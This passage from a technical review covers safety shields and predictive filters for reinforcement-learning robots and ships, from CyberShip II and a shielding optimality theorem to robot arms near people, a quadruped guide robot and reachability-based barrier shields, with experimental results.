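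In some places the safety margin blocked a feasible route. The distance rule requires 13 m on each side, so the model ship can only pass through channels more than 26 m wide, though it is little more than a metre long. Much of the margin comes from the 8 m circles that join separate lidar points into a solid shoreline. But neighbouring beams are only 45 cm apart at a distance of 13 m, so much smaller circles would cover the gaps there.

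In *Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Xiao and colleagues (2025) adjust the margin while the vessel moves. They surround each obstacle with an ellipse whose size depends on the vessel's relative position and orientation. In simulation and real-world experiments, their vessel passed through narrow spaces and got out of potential deadlocks. But it could push itself in any direction, which makes a narrow channel much easier than it would be for CyberShip II.

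A smaller margin would also give less protection against errors, and Vaaler and colleagues rely on a large enough safety distance to compensate for their straight-line predictions of other vessels. The 5 m margin was too small at Agdenes, but it reduces the usable width of every channel at Sørbuøya by 10 m. Separate distances for islands and vessels would at least let an engineer increase one without increasing the other.

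The paper gives no specific cause for the two collisions at Sørbuøya. Soft constraints are one possible explanation, since a ship that has already lost part of its margin among dense islands may have no plan that restores that margin. This is a guess, because there is no record of the violations to check it against.

### What the generated scenarios could not reveal

Three collisions in 300 episodes give a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. That is a good result compared with the unshielded ship's 17% collision rate at Trondheim alone, but worse than in the generated scenarios, where the shielded ship had no collisions.

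The ship and the filter stayed the same when the simulation moved to real terrain and traffic. The simulator still computed the ship's motion with equations like those in the filter's model, and the filter still received the exact position and velocity of every nearby vessel. The new coastline and traffic were enough to cause collisions. Vaaler and colleagues list measurement noise, modelling errors and sensor failures among the problems that remain before real experiments.

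The other ships in the generated scenarios always travelled in straight lines and could even pass through islands and each other. The filter also assumed straight-line travel when predicting their movements, so more episodes would not have tested that assumption or exposed the problem at Agdenes. The 1% upper bound on the collision rate applies only if the other ships never turn.

The unshielded policy also collided more than three times as often at Trondheim as in the hardest generated case, even after twice as much training. Vaaler and colleagues conclude that training needs more varied scenarios. But randomly varied scenarios may still include few of the rare situations that matter, such as a dead end or a late turn. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) instead trains ship policies on scenarios chosen to make them break the rules.

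Replaying recorded traffic is an easy way to find such failures early. Here, 300 simulated trips revealed a fault in the filter's predictions that might otherwise have first appeared beside a real ship.

### Later work by the group

Vaaler and colleagues, who published the study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, named a robust version of the filter as a key area for future research. A robust filter plans for a range of disturbances instead of a single prediction and keeps enough distance for the worst of them. For instance, the strongest simulated current, about 20% of the ship's top speed, could carry the ship 2.9 m in 25 seconds. Adding 2.9 m to the margin on each side would raise the minimum channel width from 26 m to about 32 m, which would make the islands at Sørbuøya harder to pass.

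More careful mathematics can make a filter less restrictive. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) presents a filter that withstands bounded disturbances with milder and less frequent corrections. Its guarantee covers linear systems, but a ship's equations are nonlinear. In *Learning Optimal Guidance Schemes with Safety Guarantees for Underactuated Marine Vehicles* (2024), Foseid, Basso and colleagues, also at NTNU, propose a guidance scheme with a collision-avoidance guarantee for vessels that, like CyberShip II, cannot control every direction of motion independently.

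The group's follow-up, *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed, 2024), focused on the information that reaches the filter. The group put the filter into a digital twin of the Trondheim fjord, a virtual copy that receives live AIS and weather data. AIS messages arrive only about once a minute, and a vessel at 5 m/s travels 300 m in that time, so the group combined them with frequent readings from a simulated lidar. They fitted an ellipse to each vessel's lidar points and estimated the vessel's position and motion, with an uncertainty that grows the further ahead they predict.

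The predictions still assumed a constant velocity. They were fairly accurate in open water but could become unstable near the coast, where Agdenes and Sørbuøya had already caused problems. Menges and colleagues suspect that either the constant-velocity model or the game engine behind the twin caused the instability. They had not connected the twin to a real vessel. Menges and Rasheed (2024) warn in their review of such systems, *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels*, that a twin with limited awareness of its surroundings could send faulty commands to the vessel it controls.

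*Digital twin syncing for autonomous surface vessels using reinforcement learning* (Berg, Menges and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in the ship model. Its learning system tunes a predictive controller and estimates unknown properties of the vessel while it moves. This could make a filter's plans more accurate, but the tests were again simulations. NTNU's *Award Winning MSc theses*, which lists theses supervised by Vaaler's co-author Adil Rasheed up to 2026, includes no later title about a robust ship filter or a trial of the filter on water.

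A natural next step would be to test the filter in a laboratory basin, such as the one at NTNU. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2025) describes a facility there for testing ship autonomy, motivated by the fact that trials on full-size vessels are expensive and dangerous and simulated dynamics may be inaccurate.

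## Training with the shield on: a proof and its tests

The policy on CyberShip II learned with its safety filter switched on, whereas the water-monitoring boat got its shield only after training. Training under a shield prevents crashes while the policy is still poor. However, a learner that cannot try certain actions might settle for a worse policy, or rely on the shield so much that it crashes without it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the shield does not reduce performance in the long run if it blocks only actions that are truly unsafe. Policies often do come to depend on the shield, though suitable penalties during training can largely prevent this.

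### Why a shield might hinder learning

Engineers have some reason to expect a shield to make a robot succeed less often. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy that did not account for its shield kept proposing unsafe actions. The policy steers towards a gap, the shield turns the robot away, the policy steers back, and the robot makes little progress.

Relying on penalties instead of a shield can also make a policy worse. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated robots to cross four grid maps without hitting each other. As they raised the collision penalty for a simple learning algorithm, the robots took more steps to arrive, and on two maps they gave up on reaching their targets. Even then, the penalty could not guarantee that the robots would never collide.

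A more capable algorithm did better, but its robots still collided occasionally. Training with a shield that monitored both robots eliminated collisions. On three of the four maps the robots also arrived sooner, in one case after 28 steps instead of 43. On the fourth they took 12.1 steps instead of 11.0. These results suggested that a shield does not necessarily hurt learning, but they came from only four small maps and did not show when it would.

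### The theorem

Oh and colleagues consider a robot that must never enter certain failure states, such as contact with a rock. They use the largest possible set of safe states and count an action as safe if every outcome it could have, however unlikely, lies in that set.

A *perfect* shield φ turns each proposed action a in state s into an action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is always safe.
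- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

In the theorem, a shield is "sufficiently permissive" if it overrides an action only when that action could take the robot out of the largest safe set.

The proof treats the shield as part of the robot's surroundings. The robot starts training inside the safe set and the shield never lets it leave, so no failure can occur, however bad the policy is. The robot and shield together form an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge on such problems converges here under its usual conditions, such as enough exploration.

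The proof must also show that the result is as good as it can be. Suppose a boat at a fork has three commands. "Slow ahead" takes it safely through a gap and is worth 8, counting all later rewards. "Detour" is safe and worth 6, and "full ahead" may hit a rock. A perfect shield leaves the safe commands alone and replaces "full ahead" with, say, "detour". The learner then finds that the three commands are worth 8, 6 and 6, so the best is still worth 8, as it would be if the learner had known from the start which two were safe.

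The same holds in every state. The best value V that a learner can reach under the shield satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over all proposals, but the actions carried out are exactly the safe ones, so this is also the equation for the best policy that never risks failure. The equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two candidates for V shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ. The two best values are therefore equal.

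If training produces a policy whose return is within ε of the best achievable under the shield, the policy and shield together have a return within ε of the best safe policy's. This gap disappears as training improves and ε goes to zero.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem compares the shielded policy only with policies that never risk failure, so a riskier policy may earn more reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues saw this with four simulated agents that had to swap sides. The agents collided 14,419 times in 20,000 training episodes without a shield and never with one. But the penalty for a collision was only 1, and the unshielded agents earned more reward.

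A shield that is too strict does permanently reduce performance. If the boat's shield also blocks the gap, the best remaining command is worth 6 instead of 8, however long the boat trains. CyberShip II has the same problem in channels less than 26 m wide. The grid maps give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A single shield for more than two robots took too much computing, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried several small shields, each guarding a block of three by three squares. A robot could cross into the next block only if both blocks' shields allowed it, and otherwise it waited. Pairs of robots took 4% to 17% more steps under these small shields than under a single one, though neither arrangement allowed a collision.

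The theorem also doesn't cover a shield added only after training. Its overrides can put the robot in situations the policy never learned to handle, as happened to the mapless robot that oscillated in front of boxes.

The proof also does not indicate how long training takes. It shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge without the shield will also converge with the shield on. Algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, for example, can have such a guarantee. Large neural networks usually lack one, so whether they converge with the shield on is partly an experimental question.

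### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a small three-wheeled car must reach a target without touching four pillars or crossing the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

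The researchers could not compute an exact shield, because the standard method for finding the largest safe set handles at most about six continuous variables and the car's sensors supply 40 or 72 numbers. They instead trained neural networks to estimate how safe a state is and to steer the car out of danger, and built two shields from these networks.

The *value-based* shield switches to the emergency policy when the network estimates that the situation is too dangerous. It has no formal guarantee, since the network can be wrong.

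The *rollout-based* shield simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the emergency policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so a poor emergency policy makes the shield reject safe actions rather than allow unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues therefore call this shield provably valid for these tasks, although its networks are approximations too.

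| Training method | Violations during training | Return within the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | None on either task | Matched the best on Goal, clearly highest on Circle |
| Value-based shield | Some, but fewer than either unshielded method | Matched the best on Goal, about equal to SAC on Circle |
| SAC, no shield | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Matched or fell below the shielded policies |
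| CPO, a constrained method | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower on both |

CPO eventually caught up on Goal when the researchers trained it for longer. On Circle it still finished below the rollout-based shield.

The shield raised the return on Circle by speeding up learning, not by making a better policy possible. An unshielded car could in principle drive in exactly the same way, but the unshielded learner hadn't found that way of driving in 150,000 steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pulls the car towards the walls, so the shield saves many wasted attempts. On Goal, where the car can often drive straight to the target, the shield made less difference to the speed of learning.

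The count of zero violations excludes any collisions that happened while the shield's networks were training. They trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the policy on the Goal task. The rollout-based shield also needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly, which is easy to provide when the car itself is simulated.

These tests don't quite meet the theorem's conditions either. The rollout-based shield blocks an action if its emergency policy cannot stop the car afterwards, even when a better policy could. It may therefore be stricter than a perfect shield. The equal or higher returns are evidence that any extra strictness did little harm on these two tasks.

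### Taking the shield away

The theorem covers the policy and shield together. The policy alone may be dangerous, as in the example of the boat at the fork. Under the shield, "full ahead" and "detour" have the same result and therefore the same value, so training doesn't lead the policy to avoid "full ahead". Without the shield, the boat may hit the rock.

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* includes a direct test of this. The researchers trained CyberShip II policies for a million steps with the predictive filter on, then switched it off for 100 episodes with fixed obstacles. Because the filter had prevented collisions in training, the policy could learn to avoid them only from the penalties for closeness to obstacles (collision risk) and for overrides, not from a penalty for colliding.

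| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| Collision risk and overrides | 99% |
| Collision risk only | 99% |
| Overrides only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

A policy trained without the filter avoided collisions in 98% of comparable episodes, so training with the filter and the right penalty had not made the policy more dangerous when it ran without the filter. The gap between 94% and 99% is less certain, because a difference that large would appear in about one comparison in eight even if the two policies were equally good.

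The filter also made training much safer. With fixed obstacles, the unshielded policy crashed in roughly 40% of episodes during its first 200,000 steps, while the shielded one never crashed. A shielded episode could continue after a near-collision, giving the policy several further dangerous situations to learn from.

Results are less encouraging in a two-player version of the video game Snake, which Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Each player steers a snake through corridors to eat apples, and loses by running into the other snake. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each exit from the next crossing, usually looking 15 steps ahead, and blocks the dangerous exits.

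In a first experiment, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one 54. The shield stayed on during these games, so they don't show that the shielded agent had learned more. Its learning algorithm used only the distance to the next apple, and the shield supplied the missing information about the other snake, much as it did for the mapless robot without lidar.

Könighofer and colleagues then trained neural networks that took the whole map as input, and ran each for 1,000 games, with and without a shield. Two of the networks also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked.

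| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield blocking risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with a penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Shield blocking risks above 50%, with the penalty | 741 | 925 |

All three agents that had trained with a shield did worse when playing without it than the agent that had trained without one. The penalty reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. In this game, all four agents did about equally well when they played with the shield on, whether or not they had trained with it. The largest difference, 19 wins, could be due to chance.

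The override penalty probably worked better on the ship because the ship's filter intervened at the last moment, when the obstacle was close and easy to see in the lidar readings. The Snake shield, however, may block a corridor because of where the other snake could be many steps later. Könighofer and colleagues similarly suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a crash later is harder to learn from than the crash itself.

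An engineer can also phase the shield out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks.

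| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

When the shield is switched off gradually, the agent sometimes experiences the consequences of a bad action, while the shield still blocks most of the others. The count of 27 violations during training is low partly because the shield was still preventing some. Five violations afterwards is a very good result for an unshielded agent, but if a single collision would sink the boat, it would still be better to keep the shield on.

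The same experiments show how a shield can speed up learning. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it started earning rewards straight away. But in a task where the agent had to reach a door while a faster robot chased it, a shielded agent moving at random reached the door only 8% of the time, and the shield improved learning only slightly.

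### When the shield's model is uncertain

All these shields need a model of what each action can do. An absolute guarantee requires the model to list the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states works as long as the list includes every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the list has to be exact.

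A shield that accepts a small risk needs probabilities, which in practice an engineer has to estimate. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them before training by trying every action many times in a simulator. They calculate a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, and base the shield on the worst values in those ranges.

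The ranges must be wide when there are few samples. Suppose an action has never put a boat on the rocks in 100 tries. A 95% confidence interval for that one probability reaches 3.6%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and all the ranges must be right at once with 95% confidence, the upper limit rises to about 10%. A shield that allows a 5% risk would then have to block the action if it had no other information. With 10,000 tries and still no accidents, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

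Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all models within the ranges. As more samples narrow the ranges, the best reward under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy, much as in the theorem for perfect shields. The safety guarantee is weaker, in that the probability of breaking the rule stays below the chosen limit with 95% confidence. This guarantee also requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because otherwise no number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred.

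They tested their cautious shields on variants of three small problems, including the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. These shields met the safety limit in every test. Shields built on single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the limit when samples were few. The cautious shields earned less reward with few samples, and on one version of Pacman, the smallest sample sets were too small to build a shield from.

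A robot without a simulator has to collect its data while it learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts with a very cautious shield, records what happens, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

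This can trap the agent, because when the shield blocks an action that too little is known about, the agent never tries it and learns nothing more about it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent almost always makes at least one unshielded choice.

On a task where an agent visits checkpoints near a dangerous gravity well, the final unshielded policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and the adaptively shielded one in 3.9%, but the reward was also lower with the shield, at 8.3 instead of 30.4. A shield given the true probabilities led to a reward of 19.9 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, which suggests that uncertainty about the model caused much of the drop in reward.

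The remaining guarantee is limited. Brorholt and colleagues compare several ways of estimating the probabilities, and only one, which is not their default, gives ranges with a stated confidence after a finite amount of data. The 5% limit on risk also applies separately in each state, over the next 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least dangerous ones. In a simulated aircraft task, where the shield usually had to fall back on those actions, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

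How far ahead the shield looks also matters. In another task, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries some risk at each of its 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40% of episodes ended in a violation. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no violations.

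## Shielded robots near people and in laboratory trials

A shield cannot rule out all contact between a robot and the people working beside it, because they can walk into the robot even when it is standing still. A narrower rule requires the robot to stop before anyone touches it. One simulated robot arm met this rule in every episode and succeeded as often as it did without its shield. Shielded robots have also guided a blindfolded person, crossed obstacle courses and driven past pedestrians in real rooms, but there have been few of these trials, with at most ten runs per method.

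### A robot arm that stops before contact

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) simulated a six-joint robot arm on a workbench. In each episode, the arm must reach a random position while a person walks up to the bench and uses a wrench. The person's movements come from a motion-capture recording, so the person never reacts to the arm. The simulator shifts the recording slightly in place and time for each episode.

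The definition of safety comes from an international standard for industrial robots. The arm must stop completely before any contact with a person could occur, but contact with a stopped arm is allowed.

The policy, trained with SAC, picks a new target for the joints five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second. Every 4 milliseconds, it plans the next short piece of motion followed by an emergency stop, and checks the plan as follows:

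1. It calculates the space that the arm will sweep through before it comes to rest.
2. It calculates everywhere the person could be by then, assuming that each of the person's joints can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the next piece of motion.
4. If they overlap, the arm carries out the emergency stop that the shield checked one step earlier.

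The arm can always fall back on a stop that has already been checked, by the same induction as for the ship's predictive filter. The argument is simpler here because the arm stays where it is once it stops.

Strong brakes let the arm work closer to people. The joints accelerate by at most 2 rad/s² in normal motion but may decelerate at 10 rad/s² in an emergency stop. An emergency stop from the top joint speed of 2 rad/s takes about 0.23 seconds, in which a person can move 45 cm. A stop within the normal limits would take about 1.1 seconds, and the shield would have to allow for the person moving 2.3 m.

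In the simulation, the unshielded arm hit the person while moving in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded arm never did. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% timed out. Thumm and Althoff found that in the failures, the person was usually blocking the way to the goal. Heavier collision penalties and more frequent decisions did not improve the unshielded policy.

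The shield did raise success in a second simulated experiment, in which the shortest path led through the person but the goal itself was always free. The unshielded arm collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% later. Only the shielded arm learned to go round the person. Each collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm had few chances to explore the space beyond the person.

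The guarantee requires reliable measurements of the person's position and an arm that follows its planned motion exactly. It also fails if any part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, as a quickly swung hand can. Thumm and Althoff used a single recording of one task and left tests on a real arm to future work.

### What a collision rate should count near people

The shielded arm has a collision rate of 0% if only contact with a moving arm counts, and about 10% if every contact counts. The unshielded arm's rate is at least 20% either way.

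Counting only contact with a moving arm makes sense for judging the shield, because the shield controls only the arm's motion. But this count misses some injuries, such as when someone walks into a stationary steel arm at head height or gets a hand caught between the bench and an arm that has just stopped. A count of all contacts includes these cases, but also harmless ones, such as a sleeve brushing against a parked robot. Experimenters can report both counts, along with the robot's speed at each contact.

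The success rate also depends on how harmless contact is counted. In this simulation, an episode ended as a failure if the person touched the stopped arm. In a workshop, the person would probably step back and the arm would carry on, so some of those 10% of episodes might have succeeded. A real person would also see the arm and often walk round it.

The stopping rule suits machines that can stop and stay put, unlike a drifting boat or a drone in flight.

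### A guide robot whose shield protects two bodies

Only two to three percent of the blind and visually impaired people who could use a guide dog can get one. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, trained a four-legged robot to do a similar job. The user holds a rigid harness and gives commands such as "forward" or "left", and the robot finds a way along the corridor. The robot could pass a table safely and still lead the user into it, so the shield has to check both the robot's path and the user's.

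It therefore needs to predict where the user will be after the robot's next step. People lag slightly behind the harness, so in the model of Kim and colleagues the user's position relative to the robot returns to normal gradually:

next offset = α × (offset just after the robot moves) + (1 − α) × (usual offset).

Suppose the user normally walks 1 m behind, the robot steps 0.2 m forward and α is 0.5. The gap grows to 1.2 m and then closes to 1.1 m, so the model moves the user forward by 0.1 m. The researchers fitted this model to nine people, three of them visually impaired. When they fitted it to each person separately, its error was 16% lower than that of a rigid-harness model fitted the same way. With one set of parameters for everyone, its error was 20% higher than the rigid model's, so they decided to train a separate policy for each user.

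For each possible action, the shield draws circles around the robot and the user at their present and predicted positions, then draws an outline around all four circles. If the lidar detects anything inside the outline, the shield multiplies the probability of that action by a factor β and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A β of 0 blocks the action, and a β of 1 turns the shield off. For example, if the policy gives a dangerous step forward a probability of 80% and a safe sidestep 20%, the dangerous step still has a probability of 67% with β = 0.5 and 29% with β = 0.1.

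The table shows results from simulation. The shield blocked unsafe actions completely during all tests except those in the last row.

| Shield during training | Episodes without a collision, clean sensors | Collisions per episode, clean sensors | Episodes without a collision, noisy sensors | Collisions per episode, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (full blocking) | learning diverged | – | learning diverged | – |
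| β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |
| β = 0.9 | 88% | 1.80 | 64% | 2.52 |
| Off | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| Off, and off in the test too | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |

Adding a shield to a policy trained without one raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92% with clean sensors, but only from 52% to 72% with noisy ones. The shield relies on lidar, so it can allow a dangerous step when the lidar overestimates the distance to an obstacle. Kim and colleagues recommend mild shielding (β of about 0.5) during training for noisy conditions, but the evidence for this is weak. All the figures are multiples of 2%, as 50 episodes per setting would produce, and with so few episodes the difference between 84% and 72% could easily be chance.

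The two measures can also give different impressions, because an episode continued after a collision. With clean sensors and a shield used only during testing, 8% of episodes had collisions, but those episodes averaged 17.5 collisions. The robot or the user probably kept bumping into the same obstacle. Neither measure covers how often the pair reached their destination, so these tests can't show whether the shield reduced success.

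### Why full blocking stopped the learning

Kim and colleagues suggest that learning diverged under full blocking because the robot explored too little. Oh and colleagues prove that a shield does not reduce performance in the long run, but their theorem requires that the shield allow every safe action and always be able to provide one. The divergence therefore does not necessarily contradict the theorem.

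The guide robot's shield fails the second condition. Its outline includes the current positions of the robot and user, so if a wall is already inside the outline, the shield marks every action as unsafe, including standing still. If β = 0, every action's probability becomes zero and the robot cannot select one. If β is larger, the shield multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling them cancels it out. The policy then acts as if it had no shield when the user is closest to the wall. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, which may have contributed to the failed training.

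### Three walks with a blindfolded user

In a test with the real robot, a sighted user wearing an eye mask and the robot completed three indoor routes of 121 to 146 m without a collision. The user sometimes gave a turn command too early or too late, and the robot compensated. When the user came close to a wall or an obstacle, the shield made the robot sidestep.

Kim and colleagues also showed that the unshielded policy failed in real rooms at curtains and large boxes, which were not in its training. With the shield, the robot went round them. The shield uses only the measured distance, so it doesn't have to recognise a curtain.

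Three trips are too few to estimate a collision rate. By the formula used for earlier test records, three trips without a collision are compatible with collisions on up to 63% of trips. The lidar also has blind spots, which sometimes caused the shield to fail even in simulation. Kim and colleagues plan tests with more blind and visually impaired users, who may walk differently from a sighted person in a mask.

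### A shield that adjusts its own strictness

The guide robot's β stayed fixed during each training run. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) used a second learned policy, the supervisor, to adjust the shield at every step.

They started from a predictive filter much like the ship's, which keeps the robot at least a set distance from the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. Such a filter can hold the robot back too much, and sometimes it finds no command that satisfies all its limits. Dawood and colleagues replaced the distance limits with costs. In simplified form, the filter minimises

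‖a_policy − a‖² + ω₁/d₁ + ω₂/d₂ + ω₃/d₃ + ω₄/d₄,

where d₁ to d₄ are the obstacle distances. The supervisor sets the four weights ω, and also how heavily a departure from the policy's command counts.

The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, its penalty is the distance to the nearest obstacle times the squared difference between the policy's command and the shield's. The penalty for the same correction is therefore ten times as large at 3 m from an obstacle as at 0.3 m, so the supervisor learns not to change the policy's commands in open space. The supervisor is not given the goal's location. When the researchers provided it in one environment, the supervisor explored more and the robot had more collisions.

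They compared five methods in three simulated environments. All three environments had pillars, and the two harder ones also had L-shaped walls. They trained each method for a million steps with three random seeds.

| Method (simulation) | Collisions during training | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a shield | many | most |
| Two constrained methods | fewer than SAC | fewer than SAC |
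| Fixed predictive shield | 0 | fewest in the two harder environments |
| Adaptive shield | close to 0 | more than with the fixed shield |

Some methods without a shield had up to 200 collisions. With the adaptive shield, the robot reached some of the goals it had missed with the fixed shield, but it also had a few collisions. As with the ship's soft constraints, its plans may now pass through an obstacle.

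Dawood and colleagues rank the methods by goals reached per collision, counting zero collisions as one. A robot with 1,000 goals and two collisions scores 500, so it outranks a robot with 400 goals and no collisions, which scores 400. That ranking may be reasonable for a cheap robot among plastic pillars, but not for one among people. The counts also cover all of training, so they do not show how often the finished policy collides.

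The researchers ran the trained policies on a physical ROSbot XL, a small wheeled robot. It drove to several goals in a room with obstacles, and the supervisor raised an obstacle's weight as the robot approached it. The trial demonstrated how the weights change, but the researchers reported no success rate, collision rate or comparison with the fixed shield.

### A shield for rooms the robot has not seen

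A shield can also base its strictness on how the robot moves. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, dissertation, October 2026) describes such a shield for unknown surroundings. In its experiments, the commands come from conventional controllers, not from reinforcement learning, and the neural network is inside the shield. The shield would accept commands from a learned policy in the same way, but the experiments don't test this.

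The method, called reachability analysis, gives each state a value equal to the smallest distance to an obstacle that the robot will ever have if it steers as well as possible from now on. If the value is negative, a collision is unavoidable. For example, a robot that always drives at 1 m/s and can turn by at most 0.5 radians per second has a minimum turning radius of 2 m. If it faces a long wall 2.5 m away, it can turn in time and keep 0.5 m of clearance, so the value is 0.5. At 1.5 m the value is −0.5, even though the robot hasn't touched the wall yet.

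Calculating these values for every new view of a room takes too long while the robot is driving. Derajić calculated them in advance for 20,000 maps derived from a simulated warehouse and trained a network on the results. The barrier function is

h = d − r,

where d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and r is the network's correction for the robot's limited ability to turn or brake. The network cannot output a negative r, so h is never larger than d, and the shield never marks a place inside an observed obstacle as safe. If r is too small, however, the shield can still treat a state as safe when it is already too late to turn.

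The hardware trials used a delivery robot moving at constant speed among stationary obstacles. Each method had ten trials with random layouts.

| Method (real robot) | Successful trials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Planner that uses only distances | 2 |
| Planner with a simple barrier condition | 4 |
| Planner with a learned safe set for the end of its plan | 7 |
| Distance-only planner with the shield | 10 |

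The first and last rows use the same planner, so the difference between them is due to the shield. If the shield had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur in about one of every 2,800 experiments. The lead over the best unshielded planner is less certain, because a gap as large as 7 versus 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten. As with the TurtleBot3, ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The robot could not stop, so it could not freeze in front of an obstacle as some other shielded robots did.

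The test on a simulated drone was harder for the shield, because the drone's controller flew straight at the target with no information about obstacles. In 200 scenarios, the drone succeeded 91.5% of the time with the learned shield and 58.5% with a hand-tuned barrier function. With obstacle sizes absent from training, the success rates fell to 90.5% and 45.0%. The learned shield's failures included both collisions and timeouts. Derajić lists network error, signal delays, and the map's limited size and detail as possible causes.

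### When the barrier value went negative

In the trials on the real ground robot, h sometimes fell slightly below zero, which meant that a collision was unavoidable according to the shield's model. None happened, because the map shows each obstacle larger than it really is, to allow for the robot's size and an extra safety margin. The robot was on course to enter the margin, not to hit the obstacle itself, and the shield quickly steered it so that h became positive again.

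*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025), the original paper on this shield, attributed the dips to measurement noise and to differences between the real robot and its model. The dissertation describes these only as possible causes. Whatever the cause, the mathematical guarantee does not apply while h is negative, so the robot depended on its margin then.

The size of this margin can be roughly estimated. At 1 m/s, distances on a map that refreshes 20 times a second can be off by 5 cm. The map's cells are 6 cm wide, which adds another 6 cm. A lidar error of 5 cm, the figure Kim and colleagues give for the guide robot's sensor, brings the total to 16 cm. Every tenth of a second of delay in the computer or motors adds 10 cm.

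The dips in h are also useful evidence, because a count of ten successes out of ten doesn't show how close the robot came to a collision. An engineer can see from the record of h that the robot used part of its margin, measure how much, and correct this before a collision happens.

### Driving among pedestrians

Derajić built a second shield to avoid moving pedestrians. It calculates a barrier value for each nearby pedestrian and combines these into a single value no higher than the lowest. This makes the shield somewhat more cautious in a crowd. With the setting used for the ground robot and 15 equally threatening pedestrians, the combined value is 0.68 m lower than the value for any one of them.

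This shield allows for a much narrower range of human movement than the robot arm's shield. It assumes that pedestrians walk at a steady speed of up to 1.2 m/s and turn by no more than 20 degrees per second. The robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and could not stop in these tests. If the shield had to allow for a person moving at 2 m/s in any direction, no position in the open would count as safe, because that person could always catch the robot.

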